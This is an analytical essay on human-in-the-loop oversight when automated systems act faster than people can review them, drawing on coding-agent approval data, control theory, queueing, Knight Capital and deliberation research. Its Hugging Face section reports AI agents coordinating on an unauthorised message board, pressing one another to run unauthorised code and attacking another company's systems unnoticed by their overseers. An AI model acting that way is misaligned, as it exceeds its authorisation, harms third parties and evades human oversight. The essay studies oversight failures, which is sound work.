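# Human-in-the-loop design and human agency when machines decide faster than people

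## The argument and its terms

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that a person takes part in its decisions. For example, a clerk confirms a loan refusal that a program has drafted, or an officer authorises a strike that a targeting system has proposed. The idea comes partly from aviation, and regulators have since adopted it as a safeguard for artificial intelligence. Many automated systems now make and carry out decisions faster than a person can examine them, which puts the practice in doubt. One defence of the practice is that nobody can deliberate, consent or answer for a judgment at machine speed, so people keep control of outcomes as long as decisions must pass through someone who is doing those things.

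Coding agents show the difficulty on a small scale. A coding agent is a program, driven by a language model, that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual setting, it asks the user for permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. A classifier, a second program that checks each command,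 blocked 937 of the same 1,053. In August 2026, the company made the classifier the default, in place of human approval, for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

These figures come from a vendor and support its own decision. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and developers may well read more carefully when their own code is at risk. The decline over a session is also uncertain, because each tester met only one dangerous command and the late group may contain more people who click fast. Still, the finding would survive a large correction to the 13.6% figure. In the same report, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is evidence against plain laziness.

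The agent in this case ran no command until someone pressed a key, so a user could have taken ten minutes to think. But it produced requests so quickly that reading each one properly would have used up the time the agent was meant to save. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which intermediate steps and outputs arrive faster than users can meaningfully review them, and users approve request after request and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

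### Machine tempo and human agency

Machine tempo is a rate of deciding and acting at which a person cannot examine each decision before it takes effect. It depends on how fast decisions take effect compared with how fast someone can understand them, so the definition sets no fixed threshold in milliseconds.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science* by the mathematician who founded cybernetics, already had the comparison in this form. He was attacking the comfortable view that a machine people have made must stay open to their interference at any time. Perhaps we can in principle understand any machine we build, he allowed, but the understanding may arrive long after the machine has finished its task, and criticism that arrives then has no effect. A driver who sees a wall too late has working brakes and hits the wall anyway. Wiener added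 that the power to stop a machine is useless without timely information about when to stop it, and he compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because his limbs do not report their position. His industrial example is a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock, having learned six months late that he should have stopped. Nothing in that factory is fast by the clock. The feedback is slow relative to the process, and that is enough. (The mathematics of such delays comes in the next section.)

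A gate is a point at which the process waits until a person acts. It takes a system out of machine tempo, but only by stopping its work. *Relic* (2026) describes an organisation of AI agents directed by a human, and this trade-off appeared in its trial walkthroughs. Clearer displays helped evaluators grasp the situation sooner, but useful work still went ahead while they deliberated. Pausing the agents restored control, but if every consequential decision needs a pause, the result is less an autonomous organisation than "a workflow that repeatedly waits for a human operator".

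Human agency is the capacity of people, individually or together, to form their own goals and make outcomes depend on those goals. Computer scientists usually mean less than this by "agency". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes a general consensus that agency is the capacity to act independently, make decisions and influence an environment in pursuit of goals, and notes that the field applies looser conditions to AI than anyone applies to humans. Human agency also requires reflection. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), drawing on the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor, contrasts a dog that eats when hungry with a person who asks why she eats under stress, disapproves of it, and makes a rule for herself.

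The definition therefore has two parts, and a person can lose either one. She may think hard about a decision that her conclusion can't change, or the decision may depend entirely on her keystroke even though she has no view about it. Most of Anthropic's testers seem to have been in the second position. They could have stopped the command by refusing, but they approved it, apparently without forming an opinion of it.

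Control over pace can be part of agency. *Reflective Computing* (2026) calls this "tempo agency", meaning that the person has the final say over slowing down, speeding up, pausing, resuming or declining. In 38% of the interactive systems it examined, the system or its designer started and timed essentially all the interaction. Some of these systems were deliberately slow, such as Photobox, a device that prints photographs at intervals the household cannot change. A slow machine can therefore leave people with as little say over timing as a fast one. Similarly, a pause imposed by the designer gives a reviewer time, but she still doesn't control how that time is set.

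### How the phrase spread

Mitchell and colleagues trace the term "human in the loop" through three lineages that have now merged. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people supply labels and corrections from which a model learns. A user of a coding agent may fill all three roles in one afternoon, stopping a bad command, authorising a good one, and generating training data with both decisions.

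The loop was originally a circuit in a control system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find what may be one of its earliest appearances in drawings by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. A sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives an actuator, and an extended circuit lets a human monitor, operate or reprogram the whole system. Sheridan worked on the remote control of machines in places that people could not easily reach. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how operators control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. That report is the source of the "levels of automation", a scale that runs from full human control to full machine control. Researchers soon noticed how high levels of automation affected operators. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control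 Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

The weapons debate added the term "on the loop" to "in the loop". A person *in* the loop must act before the system can complete its task, while a person *on* the loop supervises and can intervene, but the system proceeds freely. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) cites a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch among its sources for the distinction. Software developers have since borrowed both terms, along with "out of the loop" for an agent that acts alone. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", which here means the standing specifications under which developers let agents run. It found a human approval step in 36% of them, mostly where an action was destructive,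 touched a live system, moved money or reached outside the organisation.

Wilson and colleagues think the loop metaphor has done harm as it has spread to other settings. In Sheridan's circuit, information comes in from the sensors and instructions go back out to the actuators. A system that scores loan applicants has no such return path, since its decision does not routinely flow back to the many places its information came from. In everyday English, being kept in the loop means being told what is going on without being expected to act. A vendor who advertises a human in the loop can therefore imply that a person helps control the system when that person is only kept informed, which Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing". They want readers to ask what effect the human has on the decision and whether anybody has evidence of it.

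### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) also object to the spatial picture and replace it with a causal one. A person H is in the loop with respect to a decision process P if and only if no run of P can effectively produce a decision without H's contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process steps in. H is on the loop if and only if every default run of P produces a decision, but there is some possible run in which H intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides that decision, or changes P itself. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

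In the levels of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then proceeds. Baum and Laux point out that this changes the human's causal role in kind, although the scale presents it as one more small step towards machine authority. If the human doesn't answer, the computer does not act at level 5, but at level 6 it acts once the time runs out. With slow machines this difference may seldom affect the outcome, because the human usually answers. At machine speed the human usually doesn't answer in time, so the default determines nearly every outcome.

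A mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, but a supervisor who watches and rightly does nothing is not one, although she would have resisted a bad decision. A person on the loop who does intervene becomes necessary for that particular decision, which is why the two roles can feel alike to the people in them.

The classification depends on which decision is in question, as Baum and Laux illustrate with a car. The driver is a gate for lane changes, because the car asks her to confirm each one. She is a switch for routing, because the car picks its own route around traffic but she can overrule it. In an emergency the car brakes on its own, too quickly for anyone to correct it in the moment, but she still has an influence over the braking if she can set the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within legal limits. The question "Is there a human in the loop?"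 therefore can't be answered until someone specifies the decision, which gives some latitude to anyone who wants a particular answer. A chief executive who approves a strategy is a gate for that strategy, but *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) observes that the executive's authority may still be nominal if an AI system then carries out the strategy through thousands of small decisions that no human reviews.

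On-the-loop oversight has three temporal modes. In the synchronous mode, a person monitors operations as they happen and can intervene immediately. In the asynchronous mode, she reviews logs or audits afterward and adjusts how the system will behave in future. In the anticipatory mode, she sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on what it does. Baum and Laux separate synchronous from asynchronous oversight by whether the reviewer can still change a decision before it takes effect, not by elapsed time. If an office holds a day's decisions overnight and releases them after review, the reviewer is therefore synchronous "with latency". Only synchronous oversight can alter an individual decision, and without such a hold, machine tempo rules it out by definition. Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory oversight, which a later section covers, may stay viable where the reactive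 modes fail.

### Three premises

In these terms the defence of human roles runs as follows.

1. Some functions in a decision are time-dependent: they stop being what they are when someone compresses them below the time people need for them.
2. The people who perform those functions thereby shape the outcome, for reasons of their own.
3. An arrangement that sends decisions through those people can last under pressure to go faster.

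If all of that is true, people keep their agency over systems that would otherwise run at machine speed, because the decisions have to pass through a person.

The argument's opening premise, that "judgment takes time", comes from Susser's *Decision Time* (2022), an essay on the ethics of algorithmic speed. Susser gives two reasons for it, which support different conclusions. The first is that the thing being judged unfolds over time. A message that threatens to kill its recipient looks like abuse until later posts show that the recipient had lured the sender to a surprise party, and a faster processor cannot read those posts before they are written. This is a good reason to wait, but a machine can wait as well as a person can. The second reason is that judgment is a social practice as well as a way of finding things out. We expect those who judge to be deliberate, impartial and accountable,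 and speeding them up can change whether they are. A defence of human roles needs a reason like the second, and probably a stronger one, because it has to show that people must do the slow part. Susser does not claim that speed is always bad.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* argues that it matters that people perform the function because humans can bear moral responsibility, and because they can appreciate and respond to situations in ways nobody can write down as rules. Even if both claims are true, these capacities shape an outcome only when someone exercises them. The premise that people shape the outcome is therefore a claim about what they actually do at the gate, and the approval prompts show how it can fail. Human involvement is nominal when a human step is formally required but leaves the outcome as the machine proposed it, whatever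 the proposal's merits. A reviewer who approves 97% of proposals because 97% are sound, and who would have stopped the rest, is therefore more than nominally involved.

The premise about lasting is the most openly empirical of the three. *Delegation Without Living Governance* predicts that once human involvement reduces efficiency, the system will bypass it. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements, but some are available for the coding tool. Before the default changed, Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users were removing the checks themselves well before the company did. But in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, developers kept an approval step in 36% of loops, mostly at the points where a mistake would have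 serious consequences. Perhaps approval steps last where an error would be worse than a delay. That result would be too narrow to support the premise for decisions in general.

### Enough for agency, or required for it

"Humans must stay in the loop" can mean that human roles of this kind are sufficient for agency or that they are necessary for it. Even if all three premises are true, the argument shows only that they are sufficient, so people keep their agency where decisions pass through people who really deliberate about them, consent to them or answer for them. The premises don't show that people lose their agency wherever no one is in the loop.

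The sufficient reading is hard to defend if "in the loop" means only what it does in the causal definition, because a person can occupy the gate without judging anything. Baum and Laux say that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without genuine judgment, is not an overseer. They see the same gap in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so by its wording even a perfunctory human step takes a decision outside its scope. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires that people oversee high-risk systems effectively, and a well-prepared person on the loop may do that better than an inattentive person in it. Wilson and colleagues add that rules like Article 22 give a company an incentive to describe its system as having a human in the loop and do nothing more. A defender can repair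 the sufficient reading by requiring the person at the gate to perform the time-dependent function, not merely hold the post. That makes the claim far more plausible, but also far harder to check from outside.

It also matters whose agency is preserved. A gate that preserves the judgment of the clerk who confirms loan refusals may do nothing for the applicant who receives one. The definition of agency allows for people acting together, so the clerk might act on behalf of a public that includes the applicant, but only if an institution arranges for it.

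The hardest cases for the necessary reading are in computer security, where a machine that is leaking data has to be quarantined before anyone can be reached. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that requiring approval for each action in such cases would give only the appearance of control, and that in practice people would remove the requirement. It proposes that an accountable person authorise in advance an "action envelope", a class of actions the machine may take at speed, all of them reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any action outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine cannot take it. If the machine really is confined to the envelope, outcomes depend on ends that a person formed, even though no one approved each action as it happened. The same is true of the driver who set her own braking distance, and it would be odd to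 say that she had lost her agency because the car brakes faster than she can.

One reply is that limits set in advance reflect only the ends their author thought of. *Delegation Without Living Governance* argues that a rule written in 2024 cannot anticipate what an agentic system will decide in 2026. Baum and Laux have a partial answer, because on their account a person exercises anticipatory oversight only if she can inspect what the system did and revise the limits. Another reply defends a weaker form of the necessary reading. Someone had to approve the limits, and she was a gate for that decision, so perhaps agency requires a human in the loop when limits are set, if not at each action. This seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than the slogan appeared to make, since the machine acts alone between revisions. How much control the person who sets the limits keeps depends on how much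 the machine can do in that interval.

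## How a difference in speed takes control away

How much a machine can do between two human interventions depends on delay and volume, which people often treat as one problem. Delay is the time between an event and a correction based on it. Volume is the number of decisions each person has to examine. Wiener's bottle factory had a delay problem but hardly any volume problem, since its owner had only one decision to make. An office that holds 4,000 requests until two clerks have looked at them has a volume problem. No request takes effect too soon, but the clerks have too many to read properly. Hiring more clerks would help, whereas more staff at the factory would not have shortened the delay.

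### Correcting a process from old information

Suppose that some quantity has moved away from where people want it, and that the deviation, y, feeds on itself. An epidemic does this, as does a fault that causes further faults. Left alone, the deviation grows at a rate a times its current size, so it doubles every 0.693/a units of time. A supervisor pushes back in proportion to the deviation she sees, with a strength k. If she saw it instantly, any k larger than a would bring it to zero. But what she sees is τ old, so the process follows

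dy/dt = a·y(t) − k·y(t − τ)

*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) uses this equation as its simplest example and shows that once the delay reaches 1/a, every proportional correction fails, whatever value of k the supervisor chooses. Engineers already knew the weaker result that a long enough delay can turn a given stabilising correction into a destabilising one.

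The reason lies at the borderline between corrections that settle the process and corrections that make it swing ever more widely. On the borderline, the deviation swings back and forth at a constant size, like a wave with some frequency ω. Putting such a wave into the equation gives two conditions, a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Dividing one by the other, and writing θ for the angle ωτ, gives

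a·τ = θ / tan θ

The tangent of an angle between zero and a right angle is always larger than the angle, so the right-hand side is below 1. Each strength of correction therefore works only up to a maximum delay, which is always shorter than 1/a. Since 1/a is about 1.44 doubling times, a supervisor whose delay is longer than that can't steer the process by reacting to what she sees.

Stronger corrections shorten the delay a supervisor can tolerate. If the correction is only slightly stronger than the growth rate, a, the longest tolerable delay is nearly 1/a. At twice the growth rate it falls to 0.60/a, and at five times it falls to 0.28/a. A strong correction based on an old figure overshoots, and the supervisor learns of the overshoot late as well.

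If a process doubles every 10 minutes and a person needs 30 minutes to understand it and respond, her delay is about twice the bound of 14.4 minutes. If the deviation is 100 units at noon, it reaches 800 by 12:30, when she can act on the noon figure. If she then pushes just hard enough to halt the growth, which takes a k of eight times a, the deviation starts to fall and passes through zero at about 12:44. But at 12:44 she is acting on the figure from 12:14, when the deviation was still climbing, so she keeps pushing. By one o'clock the process is about 6,900 units off in the other direction. If she instead pushes gently, with a k of 1.1 times a, the deviation is about 4,600 at one o'clock and still rising, compared with 6,400 if she does nothing.

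### Stopping, forecasting and Ashby's law

In practice, a supervisor needs to stay well inside the bound, because she won't know exactly how fast the process grows or how much her corrections affect it. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, estimated the margin for governments that adjusted public health measures in response to daily test reports. Reasonably robust control requires a total delay below 0.225 doubling times, or about two and a quarter minutes for the ten-minute process above. Casella fitted a simple model to the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom. After early restrictions or public caution had slowed the spread, but before full lockdown took effect, cases doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days, while infections took 9 to 12 days to appear in the reports. In all four countries the delay exceeded even the theoretical bound of 1.44 doubling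 times. Casella estimated that a government could fine-tune its measures only where each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others, and that halving the delay would raise this threshold only to 1.2.

Yet lockdowns did bring cases down in most of these countries. A government that imposes one waits until the figures reach a threshold and then applies a measure strong enough to make the epidemic shrink. This can work even when delays are too long for the government to adjust restrictions in proportion to the latest figures, but the outbreak gets much worse after the decision. Reported active cases in Italy peaked at 8 times their level when the government acted, and in France at 10 times, partly because of the delay and partly because patients recover slowly. A government with a fixed number of intensive-care beds therefore has to act when cases are at an eighth or a tenth of what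 its hospitals can handle, and Casella thought that politicians without mathematical training might learn this too late.

Casella tuned his rough model by hand, and he acknowledges that no theorem extends his limit to every possible policy. But the distinction between steering and stopping also applies to machines. A supervisor who needs 30 minutes to respond can still switch off a process whose deviation doubles every ten minutes, provided that it has an off switch and she can tolerate eight times the deviation that alarmed her. Switching it off also ends any useful work it was doing, which may make her slow to do so.

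A controller can also get past the bound by prediction. If it has an exact model of the process, it can use its latest observation and the corrections already on their way to calculate what state the process will be in when its next correction takes effect. It then sizes the correction for that state. Kunisch and Rodrigues prove that, after an initial interval of length τ, a process under such a controller behaves as if there were no delay. The process still runs uncontrolled during that interval, so the ten-minute process would grow eightfold before the first correction took effect.

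The controller also has to keep updating its forecast. If it calculates a complete plan at the start and never revises it, the planned deviation ends at zero, but any small error in the starting figure grows at the process's own rate and the real deviation may never settle. Kunisch and Rodrigues show that when the controller keeps recalculating from new measurements, the remaining deviation stays in proportion to the error in its estimates. Even then, a long delay magnifies errors in the model. Someone who believes that the ten-minute process doubles every twelve minutes will expect it to grow 5.7-fold in half an hour instead of eightfold, so her correction will be almost a third too weak. Over an hour, she will underestimate the growth by half.

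People often use this kind of prediction well. A ship's pilot starts the turn long before the bend because he knows how the ship responds to the helm. This works because ships respond in much the same way each time. But an organisation usually puts a person in charge of an automated decision-maker because it can't foresee what the system will do in unusual cases, and those are the cases where she would need an exact model. Even with such a model, the supervisor would need time to work through it, which adds to the delay. If she hands the calculation to a computer, the computer makes the corrections, while she chooses the model and decides how far to trust it. This anticipatory oversight may be worth having, but it doesn't make her fast enough to intervene herself.

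Writers on this subject often cite another result, the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. The law says that the number of different responses a regulator has limits how well it can control a system. Suppose that a system can go wrong in 12 ways, that its regulator has 3 possible responses, and that no single response brings two different faults to the same result. Then the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible results below 4, which is 12 divided by 3. Responding faster does not lower that limit. *Delegation Without Living Governance* gives a version of the law in which whoever controls a system has to match it in speed as well as in complexity, but Ashby's law does not mention speed. A supervisor can therefore have enough responses to satisfy the law and still fail because she responds too late.

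Under Ashby's law, a person controlling a machine needs enough different responses to deal with the faults that would change the outcomes she cares about, and one response may deal with several faults. An off switch deals with every fault by stopping the machine, so one button can control something vastly more complex than the person pressing it, if she knows when to press it. The law is therefore useful for asking whether a reviewer who can only approve or refuse has enough options. Comparing the faults that arise in an hour with the responses a person can make in an hour brings time into the law, but turns it into a point about volume.

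### Too many decisions for each reviewer

The arithmetic of volume is much simpler than that of delay:

seconds per decision = reviewers × working seconds ÷ decisions

Two reviewers who each work eight hours have 57,600 seconds between them. If 4,000 requests arrive in that time, each request gets 14.4 seconds, with no allowance for breaks or finding the file. To give every request five minutes, the office would need 42 reviewers. With two, it can give a five-minute review to 192 requests, fewer than one in twenty, and must either approve the rest with little or no review or let them pile up.

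A gate removes the delay problem for each decision, but it doesn't give reviewers any more time in the day. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of several AI agents fail. Oversight saturates when decisions arrive faster than people can review them. Each further decision then either waits or passes with less scrutiny.

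Delays build up well before cases arrive as fast as a reviewer can clear them, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, cases reach a single reviewer at random, and reviews vary in length around an average. If that average is five minutes, she would clear 12 cases an hour at full capacity. The average time from a case's arrival to its clearance is the average review time divided by the fraction of the time that she is idle.

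| Load on the reviewer | Cases arriving per hour | Average time to clear a case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 9.6 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 10.8 | 50 minutes |
| 98% | 11.8 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

When the reviewer goes from being busy 90% of the time to 98%, she receives only about one more case an hour, but the average time to clear a case grows fivefold. If several cases arrive together, she can work off the backlog only in her spare time, and at 98% she has hardly any. If every review took exactly five minutes, the averages would be roughly half as long but would climb just as steeply. At 100%, with random arrivals, the backlog and the average time to clear a case grow without limit.

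A queue thus turns volume into delay. For a process that doubles every ten minutes, the bound is 14.4 minutes. A reviewer who needs five minutes for a case responds within that time on average only if her load stays below about 65%. An organisation that wants to keep control of such a process therefore has to pay her to be idle for more than a third of the day, and few managers would recognise that idle time as a safety margin.

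She can't reduce the number of requests, and she usually can't hire a colleague. The length of each review is the one thing in her hands, and a small cut has a very large effect. If she works at 98% load and takes four minutes over each case instead of five, her load falls to about 78%, and the average time to clear a case drops from over four hours to less than twenty minutes. Everybody who is waiting notices the improvement at once. If the missing minute lets an error through, someone may discover it months later, or never. Under those conditions, shorter reviews are what one should expect even from a conscientious person, and the easiest minute to save is the one she would have spent checking whether the machine was right. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, makes that minute easier still to give up; the experiments on it come in a later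 section.)

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than 460 million dollars through a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

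Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before August 1, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had used a counter to detect when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code. When the market opened and orders reached the eighth server, it sent out trade after trade without detecting that the orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

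Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening of the market. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, so people had to notice problems themselves, and it didn't display the limits they needed to know. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The account holding these positions had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which triggered the old function on those servers too.

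The delay bound does not strictly apply to this case, because nothing in the SEC's account suggests that the error doubled at regular intervals. When a fault does damage at a steady rate, the loss is the rate multiplied by the delay, and here the rate averaged about 10 million dollars a minute. But the attempted repair resembles the supervisor who overshoots, because staff misunderstood the system and applied a strong correction that made the problem worse.

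Knight had plenty of time to prevent the loss before the market opened, so slowness alone doesn't explain it either. Between 8:01 that morning and the opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the episode, and Knight had several days to do that. Once trading began, people had very little time to act, but an automatic limit on the firm's total position could have halted the router, much as the circuit breakers that followed the Flash Crash of 2010 halt trading in a share. Staff could also have disconnected the router themselves, although the SEC noted that they had no clear guidance on when to do so. Wiener thought a stop switch was useless without that kind of information.

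### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the first message on the agents' main unauthorised message board to the evening of July 8. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

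OpenAI took considerably longer to find out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its investigators connected the agents to the attack on July 20. That was twelve days after the first message, nine days after the attack began, and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The agents on the board made decisions much faster. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent had held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A human supervisor would have had six minutes to find the exchange, understand it and object.

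At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages take about 583 hours to read, or 73 eight-hour days for one person. The agents produced them over roughly five days, so five people reading around the clock could have kept up on average. They would have fallen behind on July 11, when traffic peaked, and a terse message about a technical exploit may take longer than 30 seconds to understand. Still, a large company could have found enough readers. Nobody read the messages in time mainly because the people in charge didn't know what the board was.

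*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not recognize the significance of this. For over a month, one group of people had relevant information that did not get through to another, and machine speed does not explain that failure. Hugging Face did better. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a July 21 statement that Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, had already detected and stopped the activity on its systems when the two companies made contact.

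The investigation afterward is stronger evidence of saturation than the incident itself. The agents had already stopped, so the METR and Redwood researchers did not have to keep pace with them. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They could not read the material themselves, and METR says they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", at a cost of roughly 400,000 dollars in computing credits. Reviewing logs afterward removes the deadline for preventing harm, but the review-time formula still applies.

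OpenAI concluded that it needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and is putting more computing power into automated monitoring. That may well be the only way to watch so many agents. It also means that the human reviewer reads only the messages a machine selects. There may then be few enough for her to manage, but an error in the selection can hide a message she needed to see.

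## Deliberation and consent as functions that take human time

When OpenAI moves the monitoring of its agents from people to machines, the monitoring still gets done, because a program that detects an intrusion in one second has still detected it. The first premise of the defence of human roles is that some functions, those that depend on time, are lost in such a move. Among the things people do together, the usual examples are deliberation and consent. (The next section covers the judgment of one person who must answer for it.) Whether the premise is true of deliberation and consent depends on why they are slow.

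### Three sources of slowness

A decision can take a long time because human brains are slow, because the procedure is slow, or because the function consists of particular people working something through. In practice, these causes are mixed. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how the United States reformed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The process took 20 years and many rounds of consultation among experts, patients and advocates, who arrived at a widely praised formula that weighs ten variables. Forming a view on ten variables doesn't take 20 years, so most of that time presumably went on something other than deliberation.

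Some of the slowness in public life comes from rules that a legislature could change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the FDA must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If the law required only five days' notice, the advisers could have the same discussion sooner.

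Other functions are slow only because people perform them, and the remedy is to hand the work to a machine. Clerks take all night to count ballots by hand, whereas a scanner takes minutes and the result is still a count.

A function is strictly time-dependent only if no change of rules can remove the need for people's time and any faster substitute produces something different. For example, a translation program can turn a Korean letter into English in a second. That is enough for someone who only wants to read the letter, but it doesn't teach her Korean.

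Procedure and function are hard to separate because procedures often protect functions. Outsiders use the 15 days before an FDA meeting to read the papers and find someone to speak for them. The exact number of days is arbitrary, but outsiders need some notice. With only an hour's notice, the advisers could still meet, but most of the people affected couldn't take part.

### What deliberation needs time for

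Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against a course of action, and in politics this usually involves discussion with people who see the matter differently. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, call it inherently slow because participants have to understand other perspectives, revise their beliefs and reach an accommodation they can justify to each other. They argue that compressing this work sacrifices "the preference transformation that gives deliberation its democratic value". They would let AI make information easier to get, for example through summaries and translation, but they don't want it to hurry the deliberation itself.

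The steps also have to happen in order. A participant can't answer an objection until she has understood it, and her answer may change what the objector wants to say next. So while adding reviewers shortens a queue, adding people to a deliberation usually makes it longer.

Enríquez and colleagues cite as evidence *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), which describes an experiment called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals on five issues. They talked in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to experts with opposing views. A control group of 844 answered the same questionnaire without attending. Democrats and Republicans began sharply polarised on 26 of the proposals. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*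 (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26, in some cases because one party had shifted by 40 percentage points. The control group's positions hardly changed. In earlier experiments that tested the effect of information separately, people who only received the briefing material changed their opinions little or not at all.

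This is good evidence that talking with opponents has an effect that reading about an issue does not. It is much weaker evidence about how long deliberation needs to take, because the experiment compared a weekend of deliberation with none, not with an afternoon. The weekend also allowed only about 19 minutes per proposal, since each issue got one 90-minute group discussion and one 90-minute session with experts, for 15 hours in all. People may be able to deliberate much faster than Enríquez and colleagues suggest, though these results give no reason to think they could do it in seconds.

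By July 2020, participants' policy views had also moved most of the way back, and the long-term effect on those views seemed to vanish when compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a public consultation is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, so a later shift back doesn't undermine its advice. They also found that participants voted differently from the control group a year later, which they attribute to greater political engagement. If deliberation matters because it leaves citizens more engaged, a faster way of reaching the same policy recommendation would not replace it.

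### Consent

A person can consent with a nod, but the nod counts only if she has had time to understand what she is agreeing to and a real opportunity to refuse. If a website displays ten pages of terms for half a second, someone who clicks in that time has not agreed to them in any sense worth protecting.

In the United States, the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 sets minimum times for consent when an employer asks a worker aged 40 or over to waive a claim of age discrimination. The worker has at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven days after signing to change her mind. She may sign early if she does so knowingly and freely, but neither side can shorten the seven days. The 21 days thus give workers time to understand the offer if they need it, and the seven days let them withdraw if they recognise only afterwards that they were pressured.

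Consent takes time only because a particular person must give it, and that person needs time to understand the proposal. How long depends on the person and the proposal. A patient may need a week to grasp the risks of an operation that her sister grasps in a minute, but the sister's quicker understanding doesn't let her consent in the patient's place.

A person can also consent to many acts at once. A customer who sets up a direct debit agrees to a year of payments, and someone might similarly agree in advance to a class of transactions that a machine then makes a thousand times a second. But if the class is as broad as "whatever the system thinks best", she can hardly know what she has agreed to, and more time to read those words wouldn't help.

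### When everything else speeds up

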